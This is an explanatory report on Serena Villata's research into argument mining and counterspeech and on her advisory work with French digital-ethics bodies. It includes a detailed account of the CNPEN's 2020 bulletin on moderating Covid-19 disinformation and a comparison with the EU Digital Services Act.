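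Replies written with the library were more factual and more varied than those written without it, and people judged them more effective. Members of the groups under attack still rated the replies differently from outsiders, though the library narrowed the gap. A model can still misstate a document when it summarises it or writes the reply, although Damo and her colleagues say that relying on official sources eliminates the risk of misinformation from the web. Coverage is also uneven, with 8,040 UN documents found under the keyword for women but only 164 for LGBT+ people.

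This work does not show that counterspeech changes anyone's behaviour. Damo and her colleagues cite a large field experiment on Twitter/X by Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, in which replies that a language model had tailored to the hateful post could be ineffective or even backfire. The team had examined quality separately in *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (2025), for which volunteers each annotated 100 examples along several dimensions.

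### The present programme

MARIANNE's three lines of research (mining, quality and generation) continue this work. To assess quality, the team plans to combine judgements about wording with formal properties of the argument graph, such as whether an argument is accepted and how strong it is. Villata's early work is most directly useful here. A program could, for example, use the resulting measure to choose which arguments to include in a summary of a long debate.

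Argument generation will start with English and French. In the planned dialogues, a system would explain a decision or answer an argument using critical questions, which are the standard challenges to a type of argument. If someone cites an expert, for example, one critical question is whether that person is an expert in the right subject. Medicine is one likely use. From 2021 to 2024, Cabrio coordinated ANTIDOTE, a European project that aimed to have a system learn clinical predictions together with the arguments that justify them, so that doctors could question it.

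PANDORA, Villata's ERC project, is more ambitious. According to the EU's project description on CORDIS, *A multimodal paradigm for argument mining*, current systems cope badly with incomplete or implicit arguments. To follow "The drivers are on strike, so let's take the car", for example, a listener has to supply the missing premise that the trains will not run. Villata wants to recover such missing parts. She plans to analyse audio, images, video and social context as well as text. If someone says "great day for the train" sarcastically, the transcript alone suggests support for taking the train.

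The project is also meant to move from supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, to unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in unlabelled material. This is attractive because labelling the presidential debates was slow and trained annotators often disagreed. But the team will still need people to judge whether the program has found the right missing premise, and they may disagree about that even more than about what is in the text.

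These are aims, and CORDIS lists no results yet, but the team has some earlier experience with speech. According to NLP-UNIBO, the University of Bologna's language-processing group, Villata and researchers at the university organised a competition in 2025 on detecting fallacies from the text and audio of the presidential debates, with 1,278 labelled sentences.

The team's 2026 publications are still about text. Elguendouze and colleagues used large language models to find and classify argument components in debates, according to La Cava and colleagues. Cabrio and Villata also wrote a workshop paper on weakly supervised argument mining with Wei Sun, Marie-Francine Moens and others. *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations* (2026) cites it. In weak supervision, a program learns from labels that are easier to produce but may be wrong. The workshop paper's title refers to two ways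 of handling wrong labels: correcting where arguments begin and end, and filtering out false relations between them.

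## Advising French public bodies on digital ethics and AI

Since December 2019, Villata has also advised the French state on digital technology through two ethics committees and a government council. All three bodies can publish opinions and recommendations, but they cannot make rules, fine a company or order a platform to restore a post.

### Two committees and a council

The CNPEN, France's pilot national committee for digital ethics, began under CCNE in December 2019 on the prime minister's initiative. Villata joined that month, according to her profile on The Conversation. The committee produced nine opinions, some jointly with CCNE, on subjects such as automated vehicles, facial recognition and generative AI, according to CCNE du Numérique's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024). Villata co-directed the opinion on metaverses, or shared virtual worlds, published in 2024, with the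 computer scientist Pascal Guitton and the law professor Célia Zolynski.

A decree of May 2024 created a permanent successor, the CCNEN, with a president and 20 members. They serve three-year terms, renewable once. The committee can choose its own subjects or take questions from the president, ministers, universities and certain foundations. The government named the members only in September 2025. Villata is one of them, as are Zolynski and the sociologist Emmanuel Didier. Claude Kirchner, who directed the CNPEN, is its president. Members are unpaid and act independently of the institutions that proposed them, according to CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025).

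The Conseil de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique (CIANum), an AI and digital council, is closer to the government. 3IA announced Villata's appointment to it in July 2025, and the formal order followed on September 8. The council has two co-chairs and 15 members, including four members of parliament. The government can consult it on draft laws, and it can also take up a subject itself if a majority of its members agree. CIANum's *The AI and Digital Council* describes it as independent, but it sits under the authority of the minister for AI, and the Directorate General for Enterprises hosts its permanent staff.

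The council proposed Villata for the CCNEN, although Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025) uses the council's former name, Conseil national du numérique. The council also reserves a seat for a CCNEN member. Villata is the only person on both membership lists, so she presumably holds that seat. If so, she represents the CCNEN on the council, whereas most of its members sit in a personal capacity.

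CIANum's *Note d'intention*, its programme for 2025–2027, covers changes in work, access to reliable information, digital sovereignty and the environment, with protecting children online as a particular priority. From December 9, 2025 to January 12, 2026, the council asked the public what it should work on in 2026.

### The bulletin on disinformation

Villata's most detailed contribution to public advice is a CNPEN bulletin of July 21, 2020 on how online platforms fought false information during the Covid-19 crisis. She, Didier and Zolynski were the rapporteurs of a working group of 12. The group interviewed representatives of Facebook, Twitter and the search engine Qwant, as well as journalists from *Le Monde* and *La Croix*. The committee approved the text by 16 votes to 1, with 2 abstentions. The bulletin is a collective document, so no passage can be taken as Villata's personal view.

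CNPEN's *Enjeux d'éthique dans la lutte contre la désinformation et la mésinformation* (2020) distinguishes disinformation from misinformation by the intention of the person who spreads it. Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive, cause public harm or make money, while misinformation is such content passed on in good faith. For example, a trader who advertises an invented Covid cure to sell pills is spreading disinformation, but a customer who believes the advertisement and forwards it to a cousin is spreading misinformation.

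The committee treats the trader's case as a matter of responsibility and possibly of law, but concludes that the customer mainly needs to understand how sharing makes a message spread. The advertisement is the same in both cases, so a program that reads only its text cannot distinguish them. The Académie des technologies (2026) avoids this difficulty by writing about "toxic information", which it defines by its effect on its recipients.

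During the crisis, platforms mainly responded by removing content, making it less visible, or promoting content from sources they trusted. The committee sees a tension behind these choices between freedom of expression, the legitimacy of whoever sets its limits, and the practical procedures of moderation.

Suppose a doctor posted in spring 2020 that the virus spreads through the air, when the World Health Organization (WHO) maintained that it spread mainly by droplets. The doctor has a right to speak. Someone with proper authority has to judge whether the post is dangerous, and that authority needs limits. The platform then has to decide whether to delete the post, rank it lower, add a warning or leave it alone. Following the WHO automatically would be quick and consistent, but it would have suppressed a claim that the WHO later accepted.

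### Why detection is automatic, and how it fails

The committee considers automatic detection necessary because human fact-checkers cannot keep up with the volume of posts. Programs look for keywords, old photographs presented as new, and odd lighting or expressions in videos. They can also compare what different sources say about a claim. This task, called stance detection, is close to Villata's research on finding which arguments attack or support each other.

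Most systems classify posts as disinformation or not, which works badly when only part of a post is false. Some score posts for truthfulness instead, but a platform still has to decide which score is low enough to justify removal. Both kinds usually depend on slow labelling by experts, as the work on presidential debates did.

A false positive is an acceptable post that the program flags. Satire and irony are often flagged by mistake because recognising them takes background knowledge. A false negative is a false or misleading post that the program misses and that continues to circulate. Errors can also affect some groups of users more than others because of the developers' choices or the data. The committee therefore warns of censorship and indirect discrimination.

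The pandemic made these problems worse, because human control weakened just as false information was increasing. Moderators working from home could not always see the violent or hateful material they were supposed to check, partly because their connections might not be secure.

### What the committee recommended

The committee wanted people to check the results of automatic moderation, during the crisis and afterwards, and authors to be able to appeal. It also wanted detection and recommendation algorithms to be transparent, explainable and open to audit, and users to know the criteria for removing, demoting or promoting a post. The recommendation on appeals covers removal and promotion but not demotion, although demotion is the hardest of the three for an author to notice.

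Platforms should also publish regular reports on their policies, their human and technical resources, and the advertising money linked to disinformation. The committee had noticed that some platforms announced measures against false information about Covid-19 while still letting the sources of that information use their advertising tools.

The committee also saw a real risk of collusion between platforms and the government. A government may ask platforms to promote its health advice, and the platforms may later want lenient treatment on another matter. The committee recommended that platforms publish the moderation mechanisms they had used during the crisis, especially those that made their contacts with public authorities transparent, and that competent authorities, including the courts, review them afterwards.

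The committee also proposed that platforms tell users when a message has already spread widely and show them how their own shares and likes add to its reach. It suggested studying ways to slow the spread of information. A limit on forwarding can be applied without anyone deciding whether a message is true, but it also slows accurate warnings.

### The cost of human checking

The demand for human checking is easy to justify, but meeting it is expensive because even a fairly accurate detector can flag many true posts. On a platform with 100 million posts a day, of which 1% are false, a detector that is right 95% of the time on true and false posts alike would catch 950,000 false posts and miss 50,000. It would also flag 4.95 million of the 99 million true posts, so about 84% of the 5.9 million flagged posts would be true.

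If a moderator spends 30 seconds on each flagged post and works seven hours a day, the platform needs about 7,000 moderators each day. Half a minute may be enough for an obvious joke, but not for a disputed medical claim. At ten minutes per post, the platform needs about 140,000. If moderators reviewed only appeals at the same pace, and one author in 50 appealed, about 2,800 would be enough. However, most mistakes would then stand, and people who did not know about the appeals procedure or had no time for it would lose out.

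The figures are invented, but they show why "human checking" needs a more exact definition. A platform could check every removal, a random sample, fast-spreading posts, or only appeals. The committee did not choose between these options, but called for further discussion of the resources for human moderation, who should pay for it, how to train moderators and how to deal with their cultural biases.

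### Who decides what is false?

CNPEN holds that there is no universal criterion for calling information false, because the information's legitimacy depends on the observer's perspective and on the society that produces it. The French text adds that truth matters less than the consequences of spreading the information, but the English version, *Ethical issues in the fight against disinformation and misinformation* (2020), treats the two as equally important.

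This is hard to reconcile with the passages on detection errors. Calling a flagged post a false positive requires a correct answer to compare it with. That answer is clear for a claim that drinking bleach cures Covid-19, but for an unsettled scientific question it is whatever the people who labelled the examples believed, so the training data is open to the same dispute about authority.

The committee identified several problems with giving fact-checkers this role. Their work is costly, and some receive money from the platforms, which weakens their independence. They cannot see messages in private groups, and many are journalists who may struggle with a scientific controversy. Some users may even take a decision to hide a claim as evidence that it is true. The committee recommended adding researchers and members of civil society to the teams and having the platforms give fact-checkers more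 information.

Governments have a conflict of interest when they promote information, because it may also justify their own policies. In spring 2020, the French government opened a web page, "Désinfox", to direct readers to reliable articles about the epidemic. The national journalists' union challenged the page before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, as a serious attack on pluralism. The government took it down within hours. The court then found nothing left to decide, but ordered the state to pay the costs.

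The committee acknowledged that even the WHO can be disputed. Official statistics have limits too. The published number of Covid deaths was at best an approximation, so the committee wanted such figures to come with an explanation of how they were produced. Judges have the strongest claim to set the limits of free speech, but the committee doubted that they could deal with so many posts so quickly, or that a national court could control a worldwide platform.

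The bulletin therefore offers safeguards for decisions about truth without settling who should make them. That seems reasonable for a short document written in a crisis. The United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of expression has run into the same difficulty, describing disinformation as hard to define and calling for transparency and accountability. Kovic and Rauchfleisch, in *L’éthique de la lutte contre la désinformation*, ask how much harm a countermeasure may do to the democratic principles it is meant to protect. The CNPEN's advice recognises this conflict but does not explain when removing a post is proportionate, so such a test would make it more useful.

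### Comparison with the Digital Services Act

The EU adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022. The act requires the largest platforms to assess risks such as disinformation and to reduce them by technical and human means. It has applied in France since 2024, according to the Académie des technologies (2024). Several of its duties resemble the committee's recommendations:

| CNPEN recommendation | Digital Services Act |
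|---|---|
| People check automatic results | Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, but need not check every first decision |
| Authors can appeal | Users can contest removals and demotions free of charge |
| Algorithms are open to audit | Very large platforms need a yearly independent audit |
| Platforms report regularly | Reports are at least yearly and include error rates for automatic moderation |
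| Dealings with government are open | Reports count official orders, but not informal requests |

The act and the bulletin match most closely on appeals and reports, though the act goes further on appeals because it covers demotion. They match least on dealings with government, because an official's informal request that a platform demote a lawful post is not an order.

None of this shows that the bulletin influenced the act. The European Commission was already consulting on the future law in July 2020. The committee drew on a 2018 French law against the manipulation of information and on a Commission paper from June 2020, so the similarities may come from shared sources.

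### Villata's own statements

Villata has said much less publicly in her own name, partly because of the council's rules. Under CIANum's *Charte de fonctionnement et d’engagement*, debates are confidential and members need the co-chairs' agreement before speaking on the council's behalf.

In March 2025 she told an audience of more than 130 people in Nice how AI can counter misinformation, fake news and cyberbullying. 3IA Côte d'Azur's *Serena Villata's talk at Curiosity Club Nice a great success* (2025) briefly describes the event but gives none of her arguments. Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *IA compagnons* (2026) lists her as the opening keynote speaker at a conference on AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. Her session, on January 19, 2026, was about what these systems are, and other speakers covered ethics and regulation.

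Her joint publications are somewhat more revealing. She wrote a 2023 article on voice assistants and conversational agents with Zolynski and the law professor Karine Favro. Its title refers to a move "towards" a framework for voice interfaces, which suggests that the three favour some regulation. She also co-wrote a survey of how machines generate arguments and counter-arguments, which appears on the website of ANR ATTENTION, a French research project that aims to answer disinformation with facts instead of blocking it. Her research on counterspeech takes a similar approach to hate speech.

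*Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?* (2018), which Villata wrote with Virginia Dignum, Raja Chatila, Leendert van der Torre and many others after a workshop day, discusses whether people can and should build software agents that are aware of ethics. The term "ethics by design" covers both giving agents the ability to reason about the ethics of their decisions and guaranteeing that their behaviour stays within moral limits. A rule that a phone assistant must never spend more than €50 without asking is one such limit, and deontic logic can express it. The assistant would need something closer to ethical reasoning to decline a cheap ticket because it is reserved for disabled travellers, if nobody had given it a rule about such tickets.

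This paper comes closest to addressing AI alignment, but Villata has made no known personal statement on alignment, catastrophic risk or how far governments should regulate AI.
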